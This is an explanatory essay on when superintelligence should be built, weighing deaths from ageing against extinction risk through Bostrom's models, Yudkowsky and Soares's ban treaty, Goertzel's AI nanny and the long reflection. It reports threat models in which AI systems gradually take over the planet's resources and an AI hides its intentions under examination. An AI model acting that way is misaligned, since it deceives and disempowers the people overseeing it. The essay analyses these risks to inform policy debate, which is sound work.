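# How fast should superintelligence come? The case for decades or centuries, and what uncertain dates mean for urgency

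## The question and the ideas it depends on

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. About 170,000 people die each day, mostly from ageing and disease, and a superintelligence that worked as its makers hoped might find treatments for both. Some people therefore want it as soon as possible. Others would wait decades or even centuries, because a superintelligence that went wrong might kill everyone.

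The daily figure comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and it agrees with population statistics. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, a page they keep up to date, give 63 million deaths for 2025, or about 173,000 a day. At that rate, 630 million people would die during a ten-year delay, and the United Nations projects that the yearly number will rise as the world's population ages. The other side of the comparison, "everyone", is about 8.2 billion people, which equals roughly 130 years of deaths at the 2025 rate.

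In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous essayist wolajacy (2026) argues against delay because never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of catastrophe, and a pause now would drive away the investment that progress depends on. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty banning it with no end date, but by Bostrom's reading they would like humanity to build it eventually, after a very long delay. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when to build superintelligence.

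The question of how fast superintelligence should come is a practical one in December 2026. The evaluator METR measures an AI system's task horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. For public models, the task horizon now exceeds a full day on some software work. In September, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems at increasing speed, and urged governments to act (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

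### Three separate questions

People who argue about the timing of superintelligence are often answering different questions:

- When will it come? This calls for a prediction. A full answer is a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone.
- When should it come? This depends on how large the dangers are and how they change with time, but also on whose interests count.
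- How should people act while they do not know the date? This calls for a decision that makes sense across many possible dates.

Even if everybody agreed that superintelligence will arrive in 2040 if nobody interferes, they could still disagree about when it should arrive. A woman of eighty could wish for 2030, and her grandson for 2060, when engineers will have had longer to make it safe. And even if everybody agreed that 2060 would be best, a government would still have to decide how much to spend this year on guarding against an arrival in 2029.

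Real forecasters disagree in the same way. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI more competent than any human expert. He expects humans to lose control within a couple of years unless the AI companies slow down substantially. Erdil puts the chance of such an explosion at around 20%, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation, and thinks it is too early to pause. But both agree that even the lower probability is high enough to demand a serious plan.

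Someone can also expect AI to arrive late without wanting it to. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu said in an earlier interview with Patel that they expected AI to take another three decades to reach the general human level. At the time, they were launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, combines a short timeline with a call to pause now. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide whether it does. The figure reflects how many basic disputes about AI remain open and is not meant to be precise. Irving doubts that anyone will settle these disputes before it is too late to change course. If that is right, choosing to wait for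 an agreed timeline before acting may be a mistake.

### Superintelligence, AGI and mind uploading

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds that level. Writers define both terms slightly differently, so a predicted date means little unless the reader knows which definition the forecaster used.

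Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and speed, and measure them by adapting tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since overtaken both. The definition leaves out physical work and most specialist know-how, so AGI in this sense could arrive well before AI that can replace most workers.

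Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest, a definition they take from Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject. The Future of Life Institute defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A system could meet the institute's definition sooner, because "most" is less demanding than "virtually all".

Nobody knows how long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take. The educational site AISafety.info says that even the more gradual scenarios under discussion take years, not centuries. It points to chess and Go, where programs went from matching the best players to far surpassing them within years, and to the help that AI would give in improving AI. Board games are narrow, so they are weak evidence about cognition in general. But if the estimate is even roughly right, there would be a gap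 of centuries between AGI and superintelligence only if people chose to delay and kept to that choice.

Mind uploading, also called whole brain emulation, means scanning a brain and running its workings on a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe a software model so faithful that it behaves essentially like the original brain. They suppose that a complete record of the brain's parts, together with the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, would be enough to build one, even if nobody understood how the brain as a whole produces intelligence.

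Uploading is another route to minds greater than human. An uploaded mind is software, so someone could copy it, run it on faster machines and, as the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) suggests in *Mind Uploading*, enhance it. Some people also hope to escape death this way, since a person who runs on a computer could keep back-up copies.

That hope depends on whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person, and philosophers dispute both. Chalmers leans towards thinking it would be conscious. If surgeons replaced neurons one at a time with exact functional duplicates, the patient would go on behaving normally, and it is hard to name a plausible point at which experience would fade or vanish. Chalmers has no settled view on whether the upload would be the same person, and would hesitate before a procedure that destroyed the original brain. Even if the answer to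 either question is no, the argument for haste can rest on medicine alone. Bostrom has in mind cures and rejuvenation therapies that a superintelligence might develop, and mentions uploading only as a more radical possibility.

### Who counts, and over what span

Whether people who do not yet exist count partly determines how bad it would be if superintelligence killed everyone. On the person-affecting view, we judge an act by its effects on people who exist regardless of it, not by whether it creates more people. On the impersonal view, good lives count equally whether or not the people living them already exist.

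Derek Parfit's 1976 essay *On Doing the Best for Our Children* illustrates the contrast with two principles. "We ought to increase happiness" is impersonal, while "It is better to do what affects people for the better" is person-affecting. The philosopher Jan Narveson put the contrast more neatly by saying that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people, a formulation that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Nonidentity Problem*.

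In practice, the person-affecting view mostly leaves out the people of the year 2200. Anything big enough to move the date of superintelligence also changes who has children with whom, and when, so different people would be alive in 2200 after an early launch than after a late one. Members of either group can hardly complain that the other date would have been better for them, since they would not then have existed. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, reasons this way and concludes that, on the person-affecting view, effects on which future people there will be give no general moral reason to act. That leaves almost only the interests of people now alive.

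Many people count this against the view, because it seems to excuse leaving our descendants a much poorer world, provided their lives are still worth living. The impersonal view also has an awkward consequence, since under it we might have to create new happy people instead of helping people who already exist.

The relevant span of time differs between the views. If only people now alive count, it is the personal time horizon, which averages about 40 more years. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of roughly 73, and rounding. If all possible future people count, it is the cosmic time horizon, which is millions or billions of years. A twenty-year delay uses up half of the personal horizon but almost none of the cosmic one.

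This is why Bostrom argued in 2003 that an impersonal utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest total well-being, should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed. A person-affecting utilitarian must instead weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe. Bostrom estimates that if superintelligence lowered everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live around 1,400 more years on average. Anyone who died shortly before its launch would miss nearly all of that.

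### The patient and the operation

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. He rejects some critics' comparison to Russian roulette because a player can safely walk away, while people now alive, he argues, have no such safe alternative. In his comparison, a patient with advanced heart disease might live several more months without surgery, with a small but slowly rising chance of dying on any given day. Surgery carries a much higher chance of immediate death but, if it succeeds, offers many more years in better health. The patient must decide whether to have the operation and also when, because a more skilful surgeon may become available.

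The parts of the comparison correspond to terms that recur throughout the debate:

- The danger of leaving the disease untreated stands for background risk: danger that builds up each year while one waits, from disease, ageing, war and other technologies.
- The danger of dying on the operating table stands for failure risk: the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone or permanently ruins the future.
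- The better surgeon stands for progress in making AI safe, which lowers failure risk as time passes.
- The patient's preference for sooner over later years stands for the discount rate: the yearly percentage by which one counts a benefit for less because it comes later. At 3% a year, a benefit 23 years away counts for about half.

About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose a successful superintelligence would have saved all of them, an assumption that favors launching sooner. Waiting a year would then save as many present lives as it loses if it lowered the risk of failure by roughly 0.8 percentage points. The reduction needed is somewhat smaller if the earlier launch might have failed anyway. Bostrom's own model of the best launch date counts years of life instead of deaths.

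The comparison with surgery suits the person-affecting view much better than the impersonal one, because every living person has a fatal condition, ageing, while humanity continues as new generations replace the old. To someone with a cosmic time horizon, ordinary deaths from ageing matter little compared with dangers that could end the whole future, such as a war or an engineered pandemic that nobody survived. If those dangers are small, that person may find Russian roulette the more accurate comparison. Surgery also differs in that the patient accepts a risk only to their own life, whereas a few companies or governments might launch superintelligence on behalf of everybody. Bostrom uses a single launch date as a simplification, but allows that deployment could be gradual and spread across many systems.

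### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on the timing of superintelligence, and they differ in what they could settle.

- Ethical argument can establish what someone who holds a given view is committed to, and whether two people disagree about values or about facts. It cannot supply a date without estimates of the risks.
- Formal models, from philosophy and from economics, turn assumptions about risk, growth and the value of life into a best date or a tolerable level of danger. They are good for finding out which assumptions matter most. Whether the assumptions are true is a separate matter.
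- Technical assessments of mind uploading and brain preservation bear on whether people now alive have any other way to survive a long wait.
- The record of past predictions gives some idea of how far to trust a dated forecast.
- Surveys of experts, forecasting models and measurements such as METR's bear most directly on when superintelligence will come. They leave open when it should.
- Attempts to slow AI down, including pauses by AI companies in 2026, are evidence about whether a delay that looks attractive in a model is possible in practice. They may also help to show how serious a problem overhang is, meaning unused computing power or algorithms that pile up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends.

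## The argument for taking decades or centuries

People who want superintelligence to come very slowly mostly argue from general considerations, such as how long comparable changes have taken and how bad an irreversible mistake would be. Their proposals differ, so an objection to one may not apply to another.

- Slow progress means that development goes on, but at a lower speed.
- A pause of fixed length stops some kinds of development until a known date, perhaps six months or ten years away.
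- An open-ended ban stops development without a date for resuming. It may end when some condition is met, such as a convincing demonstration of safety, or it may have no such condition.

Governments can slow AI with ordinary safety rules and liability law, and one large country could do much of this alone. A ban lasting decades would need agreement among all the countries able to build the technology, and a way to enforce it.

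Most writers who speak of decades or centuries mean an open-ended ban. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, propose one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, governments would postpone superintelligence until they had adequate safeguards, which could take decades.

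### A comparison with evolution

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, has suggested a pause of a few centuries, which he regards as short. He compares AI with the major transitions in evolution, such as the appearance of multicellular life or human intelligence, which normally took between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions of years. Miller concedes that a pause that long may be unlikely. He mainly wanted to remind people that quarterly profit reports are the wrong timescale for a change of this size.

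In a 2025 interview with Liron Shapira, *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, Miller gave a more specific version of the argument. It concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims that people intend. He argues that the evolution of nervous systems posed a similar problem, because an animal's brain had to pursue goals that helped its genes survive and spread. Evolution took tens or hundreds of millions of years to achieve this and never fully succeeded, since brains still pursue goals that do nothing for survival or reproduction. Miller therefore sees no reason to expect people to align a superintelligence in a few years. He says it might take 10 years, 100 or 10,000.

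The comparison with evolution is better evidence that the task is hard than that it will take a long time. We could use it to estimate a timescale only if engineers worked at something like evolution's pace, and they usually work much faster. Evolution has no foresight and tests its designs through births and deaths. It took millions of years to produce flying birds, whereas people went from the first practical gliders to airliners within a lifetime.

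Miller also suspects, though he says he cannot prove it, that alignment is unsolvable in principle. If so, a civilisation that waited 10,000 years would be no safer than one that waited ten. That would be an argument for never building superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with an argument for patience.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: a ban with no end date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, recalls in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that he spent several years as an accelerationist, hoping to create AI as quickly as possible. He changed his mind when he realised that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be aligned. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, still say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. But they argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building superintelligence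 with present methods and understanding would cause human extinction.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, illustrates what governments could agree to. The treaty would have unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. It would forbid its members to build superintelligence, which the draft defines by its ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce such a system, members would also have to stop work that brings it materially closer. A new international agency would monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, a limit that few private individuals would reach.

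A country could leave after twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and the equipment for making advanced chips. If there were credible evidence that any country, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage or bomb its facilities as a last resort. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately include no plan for what should follow the ban. They expect that to be harder to agree on, and think people who disagree about it can still agree to stop.

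Yudkowsky and Soares do not think slow progress could do the same job with less coercion. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, they say that they are predicting the endpoint, not the path to it. AI might become dangerous in six months, or it might stall for six years until someone has an insight that takes another six years to mature. Either way, AI would keep improving, and humans could not improve themselves indefinitely to keep up. Power would pass gradually to AI systems until some group of them could take the planet's resources. After that, people would do well only if something in that group cared about them.

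A slow approach might help people solve alignment before AI becomes strong enough to take over, by giving them years to study weaker systems and recover from small failures. If alignment is still unsolved at that point, the slow approach will have saved nobody. Whether it helps depends largely on whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. A review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists three questions that the book leaves unsettled: how hard alignment is, what happens before the first superhuman system, and whether a misaligned AI would really succeed in overthrowing humanity.

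#### Smarter people first

Yudkowsky and Soares would like humanity to use the time to make some people more intelligent. *Why would making humans smarter help?* compares today's alignment researchers to medieval alchemists, who could not tell the feeling of having found the secret of gold from actually having found it. Scientists ordinarily correct such mistakes by trying things and failing, but that doesn't work if the first failure kills everyone. People one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were fooling themselves, and so might know whether a solution would work before anyone tried it. Their motives would also be much easier to trust than a machine's, because they would have ordinary human brains and emotions.

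Even these researchers would need years or decades, so Yudkowsky and Soares insist that the ban must come first. They say the plan is the most promising of several options, but that it is very uncertain whether it would work. They also accept that people could reasonably fear that the enhanced group might seize power, and they recommend raising intelligence slowly within a well-designed institution.

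The plan itself could take a long time. Miller has estimated that selecting embryos for cognitive ability over a few generations might produce much smarter people within a century or two. Yudkowsky and Soares say that biotechnology researchers have told them of promising quicker methods. Great intelligence also may not bring the judgement they want. Einstein found general relativity largely by thought, as they point out, but he also spent about thirty years on a unified field theory that never worked.

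### Research that more people cannot speed up

Some research may take a long time however many people work on it. Soares gave an example in 2022, using invented numbers, in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. 900 of those person-years can be divided into five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, because every step depends on the one before.

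The work then takes at least 25 years, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. In this example, research that brings AGI two years closer leaves too little time, even if it also completes all 900 divisible person-years. Soares used the example to argue against researchers who defend work that makes AI more capable by saying it helps alignment even more.

Soares gives two reasons to expect work of this kind in alignment. The first is that talented newcomers tend to pursue new directions of their own, so four times as many researchers would not finish in a quarter of the time. The second is the history of science. General relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each seem to have required somebody to think hard for years. Sometimes a field must train a generation in a slightly wrong framework before anyone can find a better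 one. If alignment has to go through that process three times, 25 years is optimistic.

Soares grants that experiments on the behaviour of existing systems are much easier to divide among many researchers. The argument therefore depends on the missing part of alignment being a theory. Someone who expects to make AI safe through patient testing and engineering, as people did with aircraft, has little reason to accept the argument.

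Philosophy may be slow in the same way. To align a superintelligence with human values, somebody has to specify which values. Miller told Shapira that developers would probably try to instil their own, which they cannot state completely or consistently, and that a powerful system might resolve the inconsistencies with terrible results. Miller also doubts that human groups share even a minimal morality that a machine could be aligned with. People have discussed what a good life is for well over two thousand years, and hiring more philosophers might not settle the question by 2030.

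AI may change how long this takes. The serial argument is that some steps must follow one another, but a machine might take a day for a step that takes a person a month. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, examines the same limit in capabilities research in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. If researchers cannot usefully work in parallel, millions of automated researchers will add less than expected from their number, and an intelligence explosion might be slower or might not happen. But each AI researcher could also become more intelligent and develop better judgement about what to investigate much faster than a human can. That would help with alignment too. So the case for waiting is strongest if alignment requires many more dependent steps than building superintelligence does.

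Yudkowsky and Soares do not think AI can be trusted with the problem. They think a system able to solve what defeats the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and that there would be no good way to check its answer. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but nobody can yet check that way whether a plan for controlling a superintelligence would work.

### The long reflection

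The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord ask for far more time than alignment research alone would need. They propose a long reflection, in which humanity works out what is valuable before doing anything momentous and irreversible. The Global Priorities Institute, a former Oxford research centre, described this as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years, and gave spreading to the stars as an example of a decision that might have to wait (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*).

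Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, quotes other suggested lengths of centuries or more (Ord), thousands or millions of years (Wei Dai), and perhaps a million years (MacAskill). MacAskill reasons that time would no longer be scarce, because humanity would first have reduced the risk of extinction almost to zero.

In Ord's ordering of the same stages, humanity first reaches what he calls existential security, where the risk of a final catastrophe is low and stays low. It then reflects, and only after that sets about achieving its potential. He thinks people should be sufficiently confident of their broad aims before each bold step that could lock in the future's course, such as remaking human biology.

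A long reflection does not strictly require delaying superintelligence. Humanity might build a safe one early, use it to remove other dangers, and then reflect with its help. The need for reflection is a reason to delay only if launching a superintelligence would itself settle which values prevail. That seems quite possible, since its makers would have to give it some aims and might be unable to change them later.

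Hanson, an economist, thinks the idea rests on a misunderstanding of how societies change. He argues that countless small choices about work, family and technology push in the same direction and, within a few decades, add up to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require much stronger and more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war. People would also get used to a static world and come to think it proper. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

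Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, raises related doubts, some of which Hanson quotes. People may be unable to solve moral philosophy in a vacuum, and a civilisation that had enjoyed 10,000 years of collective philosophy might see no reason to stop. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting material progress could damage people's ability to reason and improve morally, which the reflection depends on.

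Part of this disagreement is about values. According to the reply *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, Hanson has no strong wish to make the distant future good by the standards of people living now. Anyone who lacks that wish will see the costs of a long reflection and little of its benefit. But Hanson's point about gradual change matters even to people who share Ord's aims. Ord asks only for the bare minimum of binding international rules and would hold back only bold and irreversible steps. If Hanson is right, gradual change could still take society somewhere nobody chose, especially if the reflection lasted 10,000 years.

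### Goertzel's AI nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) that a machine might enforce a long delay if governments cannot. He developed the idea in an academic paper, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012). In this literature, the singularity is the point at which machine intelligence rapidly advances far beyond the human level and transforms the world. The paper took up David Chalmers's remark that if no singularity occurs in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or machines chose not to bring it about.

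Goertzel's nanny would be an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by the margin that separates people from apes. Its makers would connect it to worldwide surveillance and give it control of many robots. They would build in strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose. It would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its task, and would help to abolish disease, scarcity and involuntary death. Within 200 years it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI.

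Goertzel rests the proposal on five premises:

- Nobody can practically halt the advance of technology.
- As technology advances, people can do more damage with less money and skill.
- Humans will become less and less able to monitor dangerous technologies and stop them in time.
- A nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good singularity.
- A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

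Goertzel disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the first premise. They believe that world leaders could stop AI once they understood the danger. Goertzel expected that if the United States gave up AI, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than an example to follow.

According to *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon challenged the fourth premise in 2012, arguing that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a fully friendly superintelligence. Goertzel had already answered the stronger objection that a nanny would be harder to build than a friendly superintelligence. He argued that a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself must preserve its goals through every change, which nobody knows how to ensure, and that a nanny that hardly changes itself avoids this problem.

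This approach still requires people to state the machine's goals correctly from the start. Goertzel called this tough, and wanted the machine to stay open to being told it had misunderstood its instructions. He admitted that it might misunderstand that instruction too. He wrote only "Oops" in response to the possibility that somebody might discover a fatal flaw just after the launch.

If it worked, the nanny would have one great advantage over a treaty: people now living could survive a wait of 200 years, because it would cure diseases and prevent involuntary death from the start. But people would first have to create a superhuman AI, connect it to every camera and put it in charge of the world, which is close to what advocates of a ban are trying to prevent.

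### Where the numbers come from

Nobody proposing these delays has measured how long is needed. Goertzel called his 200 years somewhat arbitrary, and Soares made up his 25 years. Miller's suggested times for alignment differ by a factor of a thousand, and the suggested lengths for a long reflection differ by even more.

The case for a long delay rests on the beliefs that failure would be final, that time would greatly reduce the chance of failure, and that waiting would do little harm by comparison. The arguments cannot show how fast the chance of failure would fall, or that governments would keep to a ban. Two people who follow every step may still favor delays that differ by a century because one thinks alignment is an engineering problem and the other thinks it needs a genius like Einstein.

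People who consider only their own lifetimes would find it hard to believe that little is lost by waiting, since nobody alive today could expect to see a superintelligence that arrived in 2226.

### The people who die waiting

In 2023 Kelsey Piper, a journalist who writes about AI, described what people would lose by waiting, in reply to those who wondered why anyone would risk the world for a chatbot. Tens of thousands of scientists now work on the main causes of death. AI able to do their work could be like adding hundreds of millions of researchers, each better than the best human. Someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then think there is a good chance of one within years of such AI arriving. Clinical trials and manufacturing would still take time, but even a cure that needed a decade of trials would arrive generations early.

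Piper, who gives one of the fullest accounts of what people could lose if AI is delayed, had grandparents in their nineties. She thought that hastening AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. She still wanted AI to slow down, because the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high.

Miller told Shapira that people who want longer lives should put the hundreds of billions of dollars now going into AI into research on ageing instead. He also thinks no machine could run human trials of a treatment for ageing in a few days. His point about speed is fair, but the money might not move to ageing research. Investors fund AI in the hope of profit, and if a ban removed that hope, they might invest in something else.

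Yudkowsky and Soares answer more bluntly that a misaligned superintelligence would kill the same sick people that haste was meant to save. They regard "now or never" as a false choice because gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow medical AI can continue during a ban, and people who die in the meantime could have their brains preserved in the hope of later revival. They add that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for the chance of a cure.

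The answer is convincing if failure is nearly certain, because then haste saves no one, but it is much weaker at lower odds. The MIRI researchers' *International Agreement* reports that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. If that were right, and if success brought the cures people hope for, a fast launch would save most of the patients who lived to see it. It would also expose billions of healthy people to a one-in-ten chance of death. Bostrom's 2026 paper reverses the book's title, arguing that one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

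### Pauses that nobody ends

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the automation company Mechanize, argued in 2023 that if governments agreed to a pause, they might never lift it. Some moratoriums on technology have ended quickly, including the one biologists observed on recombinant DNA in 1974, but others became law. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear power for three months, then made the suspension part of a plan to close every reactor.

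Barnett expected AI to go the second way because nobody can strictly prove that a new system is safe. The central fear is that an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. If governments demanded proof before lifting a pause, developers could hardly supply it in six months, and Barnett doubted that they could in decades or perhaps even centuries. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end.

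He also thought that a long ban would need something like a global police state. The price of computing power halves every two or three years, so a ban that made chips eleven times as expensive would lose its effect in roughly seven to ten years. Better algorithms would cut the cost further, and because small groups can develop them by exchanging ideas, a government would have to police speech to stop them.

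David Manheim, a policy researcher who favours a moratorium, answered that the aim is a lasting set of restrictions on dangerous systems, under which regulators could approve particular kinds of AI as experts learned to make them safe. Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant in the debate, considered global totalitarianism extremely unlikely because people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause first. His reasoning also implies that the pause may not last.

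The draft treaty bears on both of Barnett's points. Yudkowsky and Soares would restrict some research and let the new agency tighten its technical limits quickly as methods that need less computing power appeared. They acknowledge that enforcement could become much harder if somebody found a way to build advanced AI with far fewer chips. Any member could block a change to the treaty's purposes, so one government could keep the ban in force after all the others had come to think superintelligence safe. The others could still negotiate a new treaty to replace it, as countries did with the 1947 trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization.

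Bostrom voiced a related worry in a 2023 interview, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*. He said it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI, because every path to a really great future eventually leads through it. He thought public alarm was growing so fast that it might overshoot and end in a "permafrost" in which nobody could say anything good about AI and nobody ever built it. Humanity might then die out another way, perhaps through synthetic biology. He still considered this unlikely, and he wanted slightly more concern about AI than there was then.

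Rob Bensinger of MIRI partly agreed with Bostrom. He had written in 2022 that MIRI's leaders would regard never building AGI as the worst catastrophe in history. But he thought society was far more likely to do too little than too much, and that doing too little would be far worse. When people asked him for a realistic future in which humanity survives, he usually described one in which society is too cautious and takes much too long.

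Mowshowitz put the chance that AGI is never built below 10%, provided that it is not too hard to build and that civilisation survives for at least a few decades. He traced the dispute partly to differing views on how hard it is to stop AI at all, and partly to Bostrom's belief that a fearful society could lock itself into a ban indefinitely. Mowshowitz doubts that any such ban would last. If he had to choose between never building AGI and building it at some risk of extinction, he would accept a risk above 2% but far below 50%.

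## All future people: what a delay costs

On the impersonal view, the harm from even a short delay goes beyond the deaths of people now living, because a spacefaring civilisation that arrives later has less time to create happy people. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* estimates how many lives humanity loses this way. It uses the estimate to argue for putting safety first, even though the loss seems like a reason to hurry.

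### Counting the lives

Stars burn whether or not anybody uses their energy. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people, so each century of delay costs a century's worth of lives. Bostrom counts only the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes our own. In a bigger region, other civilisations would be more likely to get there first. His main estimate supposes that people could live as simulations on computers, and uses three rough figures:

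- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars, or ten trillion.
- Each star could power computers that perform about 10⁴² operations per second, using designs that engineers have at least outlined.
- A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating convincing surroundings adds little.

Dividing 10⁴² by 10¹⁷ gives 10²⁵ simulated people for each star. Multiplying by the number of stars gives 10³⁸ people alive at once. If each lives for a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

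Bostrom also gives an estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could host a person. He assumes that ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, so the supercluster would hold 10²³ people. Each second of delay would then mean about 32 trillion fewer lives, though Bostrom says only "over ten trillion".

Nobody knows whether ten billion people could live around an average star, but even if that estimate were a million times too high, each second of delay would still mean 32 million fewer lives. On these numbers, bringing space settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity, so the argument for haste looks overwhelming.

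### Why safety matters more than speed

A delay wastes some of the stars' energy, but most of it remains for later, because galaxies last for billions of years and the delays people could realistically cause last for years or decades. An existential catastrophe loses nearly everything. Bostrom defines the term as a catastrophe that destroys Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limits its potential.

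Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable. A delay of ten million years loses 1% of it. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point gains about 1% of it, so the two roughly balance. Bostrom estimates that one percentage point less existential risk is worth a delay of over ten million years. If the chance of success rises from 80% to 81%, the break-even delay is about 12.3 million years, because one percentage point is a larger proportional improvement when the starting chance is lower.

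A twenty-year delay uses up one part in 50 million of a billion-year future. The delay would be worth it if it improved humanity's chance of survival by any larger proportion.

A shorter future weakens this conclusion but does not remove it. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the value of each moment against time and treats the area under the curve as the value of the future. Bringing everything forward by a year shifts the curve sideways. If civilisation reaches a high plateau and stays there, the value of that shift does not depend on how long the plateau lasts, but the value of preventing extinction does. For a species that lasts a million years, Ord finds that one year's advance is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near future. He thinks the improvement would be much easier to achieve than the advance.

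Discounting makes far more difference. Bostrom says his conclusion can accommodate some discounting of later benefits, but it cannot be much. At a constant 1% a year, even an endless future of equally good years is worth only as much as 100 years at full value. A one-percentage-point gain in safety then justifies about one year of delay, rather than ten million.

Like most moral philosophers, Ord rejects discounting a life merely because it comes later. He also cites experimental evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when a benefit reaches someone else, even if they are impatient about their own.

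### Galaxies moving out of reach

Some resources do become permanently unreachable. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies eventually recede too fast for anything sent from Earth to catch them. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that people could still affect about 20 billion galaxies, all within 16.5 billion light years. The radius of this sphere shrinks by about one light year each year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the sphere loses about three parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year, or roughly one part in five billion.

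That amounts to about three galaxies a year. But the total is so large that losing 1% of it would take some 50 million years. Ord concludes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success, or the quality of what people eventually built, by one part in five billion.

The table compares this loss with the time a delay uses up. Goertzel's AI nanny would last 200 years, and the longer delays are among those proposed for a long reflection.

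| Delay | Reachable galaxies lost | Share of a billion-year future used up | Share of a million-year future used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1 in 250 million | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| 200 years | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | All of it |

A delay of decades causes only a small loss in every column, but the loss from a 10,000-year reflection is small only for someone who expects humanity to last much longer than a typical species.

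The energy that stars waste during a delay may matter even less than Bostrom supposed. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, so a civilisation that could release more of the rest would lose little. Computers also need less energy to erase information when their surroundings are colder. In 500 billion years, the same energy might support up to a trillion times as much computation as it does today. But it may be impossible to build hardware that works at such temperatures, and other researchers dispute the benefit of waiting.

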